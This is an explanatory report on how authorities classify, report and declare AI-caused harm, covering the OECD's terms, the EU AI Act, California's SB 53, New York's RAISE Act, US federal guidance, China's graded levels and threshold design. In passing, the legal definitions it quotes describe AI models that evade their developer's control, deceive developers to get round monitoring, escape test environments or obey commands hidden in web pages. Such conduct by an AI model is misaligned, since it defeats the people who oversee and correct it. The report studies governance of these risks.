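# Officially Declaring AI-Caused Harm Severe or Catastrophic: Criteria and Procedures

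## What an official declaration of harm is

An official declaration of harm is a statement, by a body with the authority to make it, that a harm has reached a named level. For example, the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) declares public health emergencies of international concern, the President of the United States declares major disasters, and the US Treasury Secretary certifies acts of terrorism for the purposes of insurance law. Some declarations change what people are allowed or required to do, while others only put a fact on record.

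There is no settled practice for officially declaring harm from artificial intelligence (AI). Some laws require companies to report certain AI incidents, and researchers score incidents on severity scales. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries, has proposed a set of terms, the most severe of which is "AI disaster". It is much less clear who would declare an AI disaster and what would follow.

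### Five separate acts

People often confuse the five acts that lead from a harm to a government's use of emergency powers against it. First, someone detects the event. Second, someone reports it to an authority. Third, someone classifies it by placing it on a severity scale according to stated criteria. Fourth, an authorised body declares that the harm has reached a named level. Fifth, a government uses emergency powers, for example by ordering a company to shut down a system that ordinary law would let it keep running.

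Officially declaring a harm is a separate step from detecting, reporting or classifying it, and from using emergency powers. Suppose a hospital chain uses an AI tool to recommend drug doses, and a pharmacist notices that the tool has been recommending too much of a blood thinner. If the chain patches the tool and tells nobody, it has detected the harm without reporting it. If it sends a report and the regulator files it unread, the harm still hasn't been classified. An analyst may classify the case as serious, and the health minister may still decline to make a declaration. Or the minister may declare an emergency to warn other hospitals without using the powers that come with it.

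Real cases stop at the same points. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) used an eight-step test to decide which of ten documented AI incidents need international attention. In one incident, OpenAI's internal systems had flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting, but the company allegedly did not report them to the authorities. In another, OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Gomez and colleagues classified that pattern as needing international coordination, but a classification by researchers does not oblige any government to make a declaration.

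The gap between detecting and reporting is probably the hardest to close. Gomez and colleagues argue that, for most kinds of AI incident, only the developer can see the hazard before it causes harm, and that the developer has the least reason to report it. A public health agency might recognise the resulting injuries but be unable to see the event that caused them. Missing definitions cause problems at a later stage, because nobody can score a harm that has no agreed category, and a harm without a score cannot cross a threshold, the amount of harm or risk at which a higher class applies.

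The acts do not always come in order, either. Japan's prime minister declared a nuclear emergency on 11 March 2011, the day the tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Japanese regulators did not give the accident its final rating, level 7 on the seven-level international scale, until 12 April, so waiting for that rating would have delayed the declaration by a month.

Public health law deliberately separates reporting an event from declaring an emergency. Under the International Health Regulations, the treaty that governs cross-border disease, a state must notify the WHO of even a single case of smallpox. That case is a trigger, a fact that starts a procedure, but the Director-General decides separately whether it is an emergency, after taking advice from a committee of experts. Gomez and colleagues borrow the automatic notice for three kinds of AI event: a model helping someone towards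 a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the escape or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and a developer's loss of control over its system. Each would be escalated directly to the international level, before anyone had confirmed any harm.

### What a declaration does

The most familiar effect of a declaration is to release money. When the US President declares a major disaster, usually at the request of a state's governor, federal funds become available for rescue and rebuilding. A declaration can also activate legal powers that are unavailable in normal times, such as the power to requisition property or bar people from an area. It can impose duties on others, as in March 2011, when the declaration came with instructions to Japanese local governments to evacuate people living near the plant. Some official statements only inform the public. The seven-level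 nuclear scale is meant to let officials describe how bad an accident is in terms that mean the same thing in every country, and a rating gives nobody any new power.

A single declaration may have several of these effects at once, so effects alone do not fully sort declarations into types. A more basic distinction is whether a declaration creates a legal status or reports a finding. The COVID-19 pandemic produced an example of each. On 30 January 2020 the WHO Director-General declared a public health emergency of international concern. This is a legal status under the International Health Regulations, and declaring it allowed him to issue formal but non-binding recommendations to states. On 11 March he made the statement that many people remember, describing the outbreak as a pandemic. That word had no legal function in the Regulations at the time, and he used it to report a judgement about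 how far the disease had spread.

An event's official status can also differ from an official's finding about it. Since 2002, the US government has shared insurers' losses from terrorism, but only if the Treasury Secretary certifies the act. Bombs at the Boston Marathon in 2013 killed three people, and President Obama called the attack an act of terror. The Treasury never certified it, so it did not count as an act of terrorism under the insurance programme.

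A factual finding can be false, and better data can overturn it, whereas a legal status is valid only if the right person followed the right procedure, and it is contested in court. A panel of experts could therefore establish that an AI system had killed sixty people but have no power to act, and a minister could declare an emergency in the first hours, while the cause was still in doubt.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, recommends that governments prepare contingency powers for an AI crisis, which would take effect automatically under pre-defined conditions. Officials could then demand data quickly, temporarily restrict a system's operation and open international channels, subject to court scrutiny and strict transparency rules. Automatic activation is meant to save time, because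 in the past crises the paper studies, the scale of the harm often depended on how fast governments responded.

Under such a scheme, the powers would take effect once someone established that the condition held, without a separate political decision to declare. The discretion would move to whoever establishes the condition. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point out that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether events have crossed it, can itself block action, as it has in climate negotiations. Few triggers for AI harm are as indisputable as a confirmed case of smallpox is for disease.

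### The OECD's ladder of terms

*Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) provides the most widely used vocabulary for grading AI harm. The OECD published the paper after its staff had compared more than thirty frameworks, standards and legal instruments. It first distinguishes hazards, where harm could happen, from incidents, where harm has happened, and then divides each into its own levels.

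| Term | What has to be the case |
|---|---|
| AI hazard | An AI system could plausibly lead to an AI incident. Near misses belong here. |
| Serious AI hazard | An AI system could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or a disaster. |
| AI incident | An AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four harms: injury or damage to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of human rights, or breach of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights; harm to property, communities or the environment. |
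| Serious AI incident | The same four headings at a higher level: a death or serious harm to health; disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible; a serious violation or breach of rights; serious harm to property, communities or the environment. |
| AI disaster | A serious AI incident that upsets the working of a community or society and "may test or exceed its capacity to cope, using its own resources". |

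At every step, the harm may come from the development, use (including deliberate misuse) or malfunction of one or more systems. Harm to mental health counts as harm to health. Every disaster is also a serious incident, and every serious incident is also an incident. Either a single event or a series of events qualifies, and Perset and Aranda state that smaller incidents may add up to a serious one.

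The lower steps depend on what happened to people, rights and things, while the top step, "disaster", depends on how well a society can absorb it. Perset and Aranda took this from the definitions that the UN's disaster risk office and the Red Cross and Red Crescent federation use for disasters of every kind. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths. If a faulty AI system closed the only hospital on a small island, the result could be a disaster even if few people died. A failure that killed a hundred people across a large, rich country might remain a serious incident, because the hospitals and emergency services there could cope. California's SB 53, by contrast, sets numerical thresholds for "catastrophic risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage.

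The relative test is useful in practice because it identifies cases in which a community is likely to need outside help. But it could miss harm that is spread thinly, since thousands of deaths scattered over many countries might never strain any one of them enough to count as a disaster. The phrase "may test" is also vague enough that two honest officials could read it differently.

The ladder also doesn't specify who should apply it. Perset and Aranda say that seriousness depends on context and that each jurisdiction may define it for itself. The sequel, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), lists 29 items of information for an incident report, seven of them mandatory, and leaves what happens after a report to each country. Of the five acts, the OECD's work covers reporting and supplies terms for classification, but leaves declarations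 and emergency powers to governments.

Other bodies use the same words differently. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, counts alleged harms and near misses as incidents, while the OECD would call a near miss a hazard. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that collections using different definitions may capture different kinds of event. A rise in "AI incidents" in one collection is therefore weak evidence of how many events would qualify in another.

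The Future Society, a non-profit organisation working on AI governance, uses a different set of terms from the OECD's. Its May 2025 explainer by Nguyen, *What is an artificial intelligence crisis and what does it mean to prepare for one?*, distinguishes AI incidents, emergencies and crises. According to Gomez and colleagues, Nguyen proposes crisis preparedness as a governance goal in its own right. The organisation's later writing treats the three terms as stages, in which an uncontained incident may escalate into an emergency or a crisis. In ordinary usage, the OECD's term "disaster" describes damage, whereas "emergency" describes a need to act now, which can arise before much damage has occurred.

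### The position in late 2026

Laws in several places now require reports of AI incidents. The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", and California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026), which draws on a closed meeting of 36 experts from 12 countries in December 2025, notes that neither law resolves whether a disclosure should bring automatic regulatory consequences or merely add to a body of evidence. If a disclosure only adds to the evidence, the process may well end at the second of the five acts.

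China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and a national standards committee issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services that September, as *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes. The listing brings AI into the state's general emergency planning, but it does not by itself establish which official would declare an AI emergency or at what level of harm.

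There is only indirect evidence on whether any public body has the express task of declaring an AI harm catastrophic. The Future Society observes that the AI safety institutes, which would be the obvious candidates because several governments set them up to test advanced models, were designed to give technical support and have no enforcement powers. Such powers could jeopardize the voluntary access that companies now grant the institutes. The Future Society's report calls for emergency powers with explicit activation thresholds and defined leadership. Wilkinson and colleagues ask governments to clarify who makes decisions in a crisis. Mengesha and colleagues, writing in August 2026, argue that governments should settle in advance which body acts when events cross a threshold and what powers it has.

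All three works treat that authority as something governments still have to assign or clarify. This is fair evidence that no well-known office of this kind existed by the summer of 2026, but it doesn't rule out a provision in a particular statute or a law passed in the last months of the year.

An AI-caused catastrophe might be officially declared under another name. The International Health Regulations apply to outbreaks whether natural or deliberate, so the WHO could declare an emergency over an engineered virus without first deciding whether a chatbot had helped to design it. In a small pilot exercise, Mengesha and colleagues judged that existing institutions could partly handle biological and cyber crises involving AI, but they were less confident about a loss of control over an AI system. The pilot covered only 13 of the 65 government capabilities on their list, with at most two ratings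 for each, and they treat its results as tentative. The pattern is still plausible, because no authority is as obvious a choice to declare a loss of control as the WHO is to declare an outbreak emergency.

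## What AI laws and guidance count as serious or catastrophic

By late 2026 the EU, California, New York, the US federal government and China had all specified which AI events are serious enough to report, with very different thresholds. In the EU, a single death can count as a "serious incident". In California, a "catastrophic risk" involves dozens of casualties or enormous property damage. Under US federal guidance, an AI agent can cause an incident worth reporting without hurting anyone.

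### High-risk systems in the EU

Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of four harms:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
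- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act's list closely matches the OECD's definition of a "serious AI incident", except that the OECD requires a violation of rights to be serious and the Act does not. Read literally, the Act could therefore cover a single discriminatory hiring decision. It also has no higher class of incident, so an AI failure that killed one patient and another that killed ten thousand people would both be serious incidents.

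The duty to report is narrower than the definition, because Article 73 of the EU AI Act places it on providers of high-risk AI systems. A provider is the company or public body that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. High-risk systems are those built into regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, and those with uses on the Act's list, which includes recruitment, credit scoring and policing but not general chatbots.

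A provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must do so within 15 days of when it, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. If someone has died, the limit is 10 days, and the provider must report even if it only suspects a link. The limit is two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a regional power cut, and for a "widespread infringement", meaning unlawful conduct that harms people in several member states. Infrastructure disruptions have a shorter deadline than deaths, perhaps because they can spread while officials wait for news.

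A provider that is still unsure of the facts can send an incomplete report and finish it later. The definition of a serious incident includes the causal link, so a company that wanted more time could argue that it was not aware of a serious incident until it had traced the cause. The words "reasonable likelihood" and the option of an incomplete report weaken that argument, but they don't remove it.

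Reports go to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale, in the country where the incident occurred. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures under the EU's general product rules, which allow it to have a dangerous product withdrawn or recalled and the public warned. It must also notify the European Commission of every serious incident immediately, even if it has taken no action.

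Meanwhile, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes, so even a well-intentioned overnight patch could break this rule.

Some deaths involving AI will not appear in Article 73 reports. If the AI system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, Article 73 requires the provider to report only infringements of fundamental rights, because medical device law has its own reporting rules for injuries and deaths. A similar exception covers providers of other listed systems that already have equivalent duties under EU law. Anyone using Article 73 reports to decide whether AI harm had crossed a threshold would also need to count the incidents reported under these other laws.

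Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably has little effect yet because the EU has postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. It did so in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, a regulation amending the AI Act. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the amended dates, does not show Article 73 among the postponed parts. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the classification rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. In the recitals to the Omnibus, the EU attributed the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

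Article 73's reporting duty falls on providers of high-risk systems, so it has little effect before any system is legally high-risk. The most natural reading is that few companies, if any, have to report under it before December 2027. A regulator could argue, however, that legislators left the article's own date unchanged for a reason.

Coverage will grow slowly even after 2027. A high-risk system that was on the market before the new dates comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A hiring tool that a private company first sold in 2026 could therefore stay outside the reporting duty as long as its design did not change significantly. The Omnibus also moved AI-enabled machinery into the EU's separate machinery rules, and the Commission must add matching requirements to those rules, including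 incident reporting, by August 2028.

The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. It published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September 2025 (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025). According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*, the consultation would end on 7 November and a final version was expected to apply from 2 August 2026. It is unclear whether the Commission has adopted one. If it has not, companies have only the draft's account of what makes an incident serious.

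### The most capable models in the EU

Article 55 of the Act separately requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, and possible ways of correcting them, to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Such models are the most capable ones, like those that power the leading chatbots, and the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. According to *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (Foo, 2025), the Commission describes them as models that could significantly affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society.

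The Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply, defines that phrase as a number of days. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, lists the limits for a first report as follows.

| Event | Limit |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
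| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, infringement of fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

For infrastructure failures and deaths, a reasonable suspicion that the model was the cause is enough to require a report. The provider then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

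The five-day category covers incidents that Article 3(49) does not. A company following the Code would have to report the theft of a model's weights within five days, even if the theft caused no death, outage or damage.

Providers can also group similar incidents into one report if they meet the deadline for the earliest incident. This is one of the few ways these rules can account for harm that builds up from many small cases. But the provider has to notice that the cases are alike, which may take a long time when users are harmed separately at home.

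The Omnibus did not delay the duties on these models, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) points out. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned the safety and security of models, and the Commission did not name the companies that received it.

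If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. Article 93 of the Act also lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can use these powers before anyone has suffered harm, because they depend on concerns about compliance or systemic risk. The AI Office has no deadline equivalent to the seven days a national authority has to respond to an Article 73 report.

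The Omnibus also gave the AI Office exclusive supervision of certain AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. If national authorities ask the office to act against one of these systems, it has up to four months to say whether it will. That would be too long in an emergency, although the office can answer sooner.

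### State laws in the US

California enacted SB 53 as part of its Business and Professions Code. Section 22757.11 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute" to the harm. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The harm must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, a figure that legislators changed while the bill was under debate, or more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

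- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The section excludes risks from lawful federal government activity and from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form.

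The law uses "catastrophic risk" for something that might happen and "critical safety incident" for four kinds of event that have happened. Two of them count only if they result in death or bodily injury: someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, or a developer loses control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

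The same term can therefore describe one injury, thousands of deaths or no physical harm. Some cases are also hard to classify. Suppose a frontier model helped a group to make a nerve agent, and the attack could have killed hundreds of people but killed twelve. A prosecutor could reasonably say that the catastrophic risk had materialised, because the attack that made the risk catastrophic took place. The developer could also reasonably say that it had not, because there were no more than 50 casualties.

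Section 22757.13, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Members of the public can report incidents too. Each report must give the date, a short and plain description, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of the model. It must also explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, so a developer has to classify the event before reporting it.

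The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. It can pass developers' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The section does not let the office take a model offline or give it a scale for grading incidents. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but from 1 January 2027 the office must publish an annual summary of anonymised and aggregated information. Californians might therefore learn of an incident many months later and without the developer's name.

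The same office coordinates the state's response to wildfires and earthquakes, and the governor can proclaim a state of emergency under a separate California law. A report could therefore get fairly quickly to someone who can declare an emergency, but SB 53 does not set a level of harm at which anyone must forward it to that person.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 covered "critical harm", with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. Amendments agreed with the governor replaced this with definitions that closely follow California's, including the threshold of 50. The main practical difference from California's law is faster reporting. A large developer must report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. Other states have also taken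 up the subject, including Illinois with SB 315.

### US federal guidance on AI agents

The main federal text, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, is voluntary. NIST (the federal standards institute), the NSA (an intelligence agency) and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) published it on 16 October 2026. It sets out ten practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. An agent is a system that can act on its own in pursuit of a goal. The document uses "super intelligence" (SI) to mean AI because, as ExecutiveGov reports, a recent executive order directed agencies to use that term in official communications. The term does not imply that a system is more intelligent than people.

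The document defines an "SI control incident" as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures for limiting the agent's task or keeping it under human oversight. An "SI control near-miss" is an occurrence that did not become an incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

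Neither definition requires harm, so an agent that escaped its test environment without affecting anything outside it could still have caused an incident. Besides hacking, the agencies' examples include an agent that moves physical machinery, contacts outsiders or makes financial transactions without authorisation.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take the action. The agencies treat an action as instructed if an attacker hid commands in a web page and the agent obeyed them, or if someone deliberately built or altered the model to misbehave. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the test is whether the agent itself departed from its mandate.

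The distinction is useful because it affects how the operator should respond. If an attacker hijacks an agent, the operator needs to shut the attacker out. But if an agent breaks its limits without anyone telling it to, the fault may lie in the model and other copies could do the same, so the agencies recommend investigating and pausing similar agents.

However, the definition leaves out much serious harm. If an agent disabled a hospital's ventilators on its own initiative, that would be an SI control incident, but it would not be one if a criminal had ordered the agent to do it, however many patients died. The EU's definition could cover both cases because it does not depend on whether someone ordered the action. A declaring authority that relied on counts of SI control incidents would miss deliberate misuse.

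The word is also hard to apply when instructions are loose. Suppose an operator tells an agent to get the best possible test score by any means, and it breaks into another company's server to find the answers. The definition refers to directing the agent "to take the action", so directing it to pursue the goal probably does not count as directing it to break in. But the phrase "by any means" would still make the case harder to classify than if the operator had forbidden break-ins.

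The agencies accept that control incidents vary in severity, but they have not published a scale. They advise each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, and list severity scoring among the areas for future work. For now, two companies could score identical events differently, and "significant" has no numerical definition.

The agencies recommend that organisations notify anyone whose systems an agent has compromised, meet any existing legal duties, and then voluntarily share information about incidents and near misses with specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that organisations should tell the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible. The agencies' guidance sets no deadline in days and gives them no new powers. The National Law Review article nevertheless predicts that the practices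 will become a benchmark for whether a company behaved reasonably, and that the definitions will influence contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation.

Federal guidance can also become binding through California law. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law or guidance document as a substitute for California's own reporting rules if its standards are at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chose to comply through the federal document would then violate California law if it failed to follow that document. The October practices would probably not qualify, because sharing information with NIST and the NSA is optional.

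NIST plans to add to federal guidance by revising its main guide to incident response. In November 2026, its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants, covering attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. According to MeriTalk, NIST is considering one part of the guide on cybersecurity incidents and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. The second part would be much closer to what the EU covers, but NIST has set no deadline for it. The Vanguard USA also mentions a pending Senate bill that would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents.

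### China's graded levels

China's rules contain the most explicit grading. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, brought measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents into force on 1 November 2025. They cover harm to networks, information systems and data in general, whether from software defects or attacks, so an AI failure could fall under them if it damaged a network or exposed data.

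The measures rank incidents as general, relatively major, major or particularly major. An incident can reach a level by meeting any of several criteria, two of which are purely numerical. The criteria include the length of an outage and the importance of the system.

| Level | People whose personal data leaks | Direct economic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Relatively major | 1 million | 5 million yuan |
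| Major | 10 million | 20 million yuan |
| Particularly major | 100 million | 100 million yuan |

The organisation that runs the network first assesses the incident against the published criteria. If the incident is relatively major or worse, an operator of critical information infrastructure must report it within one hour to the police and to the government department responsible for its sector. Most other operators must report it to the provincial internet regulator within four hours. The bodies that receive these reports then have at most one more hour to pass the most serious cases to the national authorities. Regulators can punish operators that report late or conceal an incident.

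These deadlines are far shorter than those in Europe or the US, and because the thresholds are numerical, officials have little room to argue about how serious an incident is. But the thresholds are mostly based on data, money and lost service. A leak of 100 million records could reach the top level even if it hurt no one, while a chatbot that contributed to dozens of suicides might rank low or not be covered at all.

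China's September 2025 emergency response guide for generative AI services deals more directly with AI harm. It also grades incidents by severity, but it is non-binding advice to the companies that provide the services.

China also links severity to official warnings. Its 2017 national plan for cybersecurity emergencies lets officials issue warnings in four colours, with red as the highest, and activate a matching level of response. The most serious incidents call for a national command centre. This is the closest of the arrangements described here to a declaration of severity, but it would treat an AI event as a cybersecurity emergency and would not require a finding that AI was the cause.

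### Which rules classify, require reports or lead to a declaration

Under most of these rules, an event either counts as serious or catastrophic or it does not, and the company makes the initial decision. The EU's reporting deadlines reflect urgency more than severity, since companies have longer to report a death than a power failure. Only the Chinese texts set out several grades of harm. The US federal practices encourage companies to grade incidents but do not provide a common scale.

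None of the rules requires an official to announce publicly that AI has caused a named level of harm. Authorities in the EU can have the public warned about a dangerous product, California's governor can proclaim an emergency under another law, and Chinese officials can issue a cybersecurity warning. Each would be a separate decision, and its grounds need not mention AI.

| Rule | What counts | Causal link | Who reports, to whom and by when | What the authority may do | Classification and declaration |
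|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, infrastructure, property or the environment; infringement of fundamental rights | Direct or indirect; reasonable likelihood is enough to report | Provider of a high-risk system to the national authority: 2, 10 or 15 days | Must take appropriate measures within 7 days, including withdrawal or recall | One class; no declaration |
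| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches under the Code | Reasonable suspicion is enough for deaths and infrastructure | Provider of a model with systemic risk to the AI Office: 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Demand information, evaluate the model, request its restriction or recall, impose fines | One class, with deadlines by type of event; no declaration |
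| California SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | "Materially contribute" for catastrophic risk; "results in" or "causing" for injuries from weight theft or loss of control | Frontier developer to the Office of Emergency Services: 15 days; to an appropriate authority if there is imminent danger to life or of serious injury: 24 hours | Review reports, pass them on, publish anonymised summaries | One class; no declaration |
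| New York RAISE Act | Close to California's definitions | Close to California's wording | Large developer to an office in the Department of Financial Services: 72 hours | Receive reports and oversee developers | One class; no declaration |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's controls; near misses | The agent acted without direction from its operator or an adversary | Developer or tester to NIST and the NSA: voluntary, no fixed deadline | No new powers | Incident or near miss, with severity scores left to each organisation; no declaration |
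| China's incident reporting measures | Damage to networks, systems or data | No need to show that AI was the cause | Network operator to the regulator, or to the police and sector department: 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others | Coordinate the response, punish late reporting or concealment | Four levels; official warnings possible under a separate plan |
| China's generative AI emergency guide | Security incidents in generative AI services | The incident involves a generative AI service | Guidance for service providers | No binding powers | Graded levels; no declaration |

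## How to set a severity threshold

Setting a severity threshold requires five choices: which harms to count, what unit to measure them in, what period and area to total them over, how to combine the criteria, and how far apart to set the levels. Evidence can inform these choices, but none has a single correct answer.

### The five choices

Suppose pharmacists in several countries use an AI system that sometimes recommends dangerous combinations of drugs. An official must choose which harms to count before deciding when the system's errors become severe. Deaths would obviously count, but the cost of calling patients back for tests and the distress of people who took the wrong drugs and stayed healthy are less clear cases.

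The official next chooses a unit for measuring harm. Counting deaths gives every victim equal weight, while counting lost years of life gives more weight to children and counting lost earnings gives more to the well paid. The official can set the threshold as a total or a rate. Famine thresholds, for example, use death rates, so a small district can reach them.

A threshold's period and area matter as much as its number. Ten deaths in one city in a week would alarm any health ministry, but perhaps nobody would add up the same ten deaths if they were spread over five years and a dozen countries.

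An official who sets several criteria must decide whether an incident has to meet all of them or just one. A threshold that requires both 20 deaths and €50 million in losses would exclude an error that killed 200 people but caused little financial loss. Requiring only one of the two would include that error, but also an expensive recall in which nobody was hurt.

The last choice is how far apart to set the levels. If the levels start at 10, 20 and 30 deaths, a small counting error can move an event up or down a level. If they start at 10, 100 and 1,000, most counting errors won't change an event's level, but an event that killed 110 people will have the same rating as one that killed 900.

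### The nuclear scale and Fukushima

Japanese regulators rated the Fukushima accident on the seven-level International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed the scale in 1990. It was originally for events at nuclear installations and now also covers events elsewhere, such as during the transport of radioactive material, according to the IAEA (2021).

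Officials assess an event's effect on people and the environment, the state of the barriers and controls that contain radiation, and "defence in depth", the layers of protection that stop a fault from becoming an accident. The event's rating is the highest level it reaches on any of the three. Failures of defence in depth alone can't raise an event above level 3, so a near miss can get a rating without being ranked as high as a disaster.

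The IAEA describes each level of the nuclear event scale as about ten times more severe than the one below. Energy Encyclopedia's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* points out that only some of the scale's numerical criteria are logarithmic, so the factor of ten is only a rough guide.

On 18 March 2011, a week after the tsunami, Japanese authorities provisionally rated reactor units 1, 2 and 3 at Fukushima Daiichi as separate level 5 events. On 12 April they replaced these with a single level 7, although the plant had not suddenly become worse. The change followed new estimates of how much radioactive material had escaped, most of it in the early days of the crisis, as KUNC's *Fukushima vs Chernobyl still not equal* (2011) reported.

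Level 7 on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) begins at a release equivalent to "several tens of thousands" of terabecquerels (a unit of radioactivity) of iodine-131. Two Japanese bodies, the regulator NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission, separately estimated the release, and METI's *INES Rating on the Events* (2011) compares their estimates with the figures for Chernobyl.

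| Release, in terabecquerels | Fukushima (NISA) | Fukushima (Safety Commission) | Chernobyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iodine-131 | 130,000 | 150,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Caesium-137 | 6,100 | 12,000 | 85,000 |
| Caesium-137, converted to its iodine equivalent | 240,000 | 480,000 | 3,400,000 |
| Total in iodine equivalent | 370,000 | 630,000 | 5,200,000 |

The conversion multiplies the caesium figure by about 40 to reflect its greater radiological impact. Caesium therefore makes up well over half of each total, although far less of it escaped. Nuclear officials can add the two substances together because they have an agreed conversion factor. Nobody has agreed on a similar factor for, say, a death and a wrongful arrest, so anyone designing a scale for AI harm has to do without one.

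The vague wording of the threshold made no difference here, because both estimates were far above it. The IAEA's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update Log* (2011) records that the three reactors were treated as one event in the new rating. That may not have mattered much either, because a third of NISA's total would still be more than 120,000 terabecquerels.

The rating put Fukushima on the same level as Chernobyl, even though Fukushima's release was 7% to 12% as large on these figures. If every level represented a tenfold increase, Chernobyl would belong about one level higher, but the scale stops at 7. Any scale with an open-ended top level can give the same rating to events of very different sizes.

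The level 7 rating was provisional. NISA planned to set the official level after an expert subcommittee had reviewed the causes. An authority whose top level depends on a total that takes weeks to estimate needs provisional ratings and should probably expect to revise them.

### Cyberattacks ranked by cost and spread

The Cyber Monitoring Centre (CMC), an independent British non-profit organisation, sorts cyber events into five categories, with category 5 the most severe. IT Brew's *UK’s CMC to rank cyber incident severity* (2025) describes the CMC's two measures. The first is the number of organisations that lost at least £1,000 in their UK operations. The second is the total loss to those organisations, including business interruption, response costs and extortion payments, but excluding regulatory fines and apology payments.

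A grid combines the number of organisations affected with the cost. An event belongs in category 5 if it affects more than 136,000 organisations and costs more than £5 billion. Because an event must meet both conditions, an attack that cost one company £6 billion but affected few others would presumably get a lower category.

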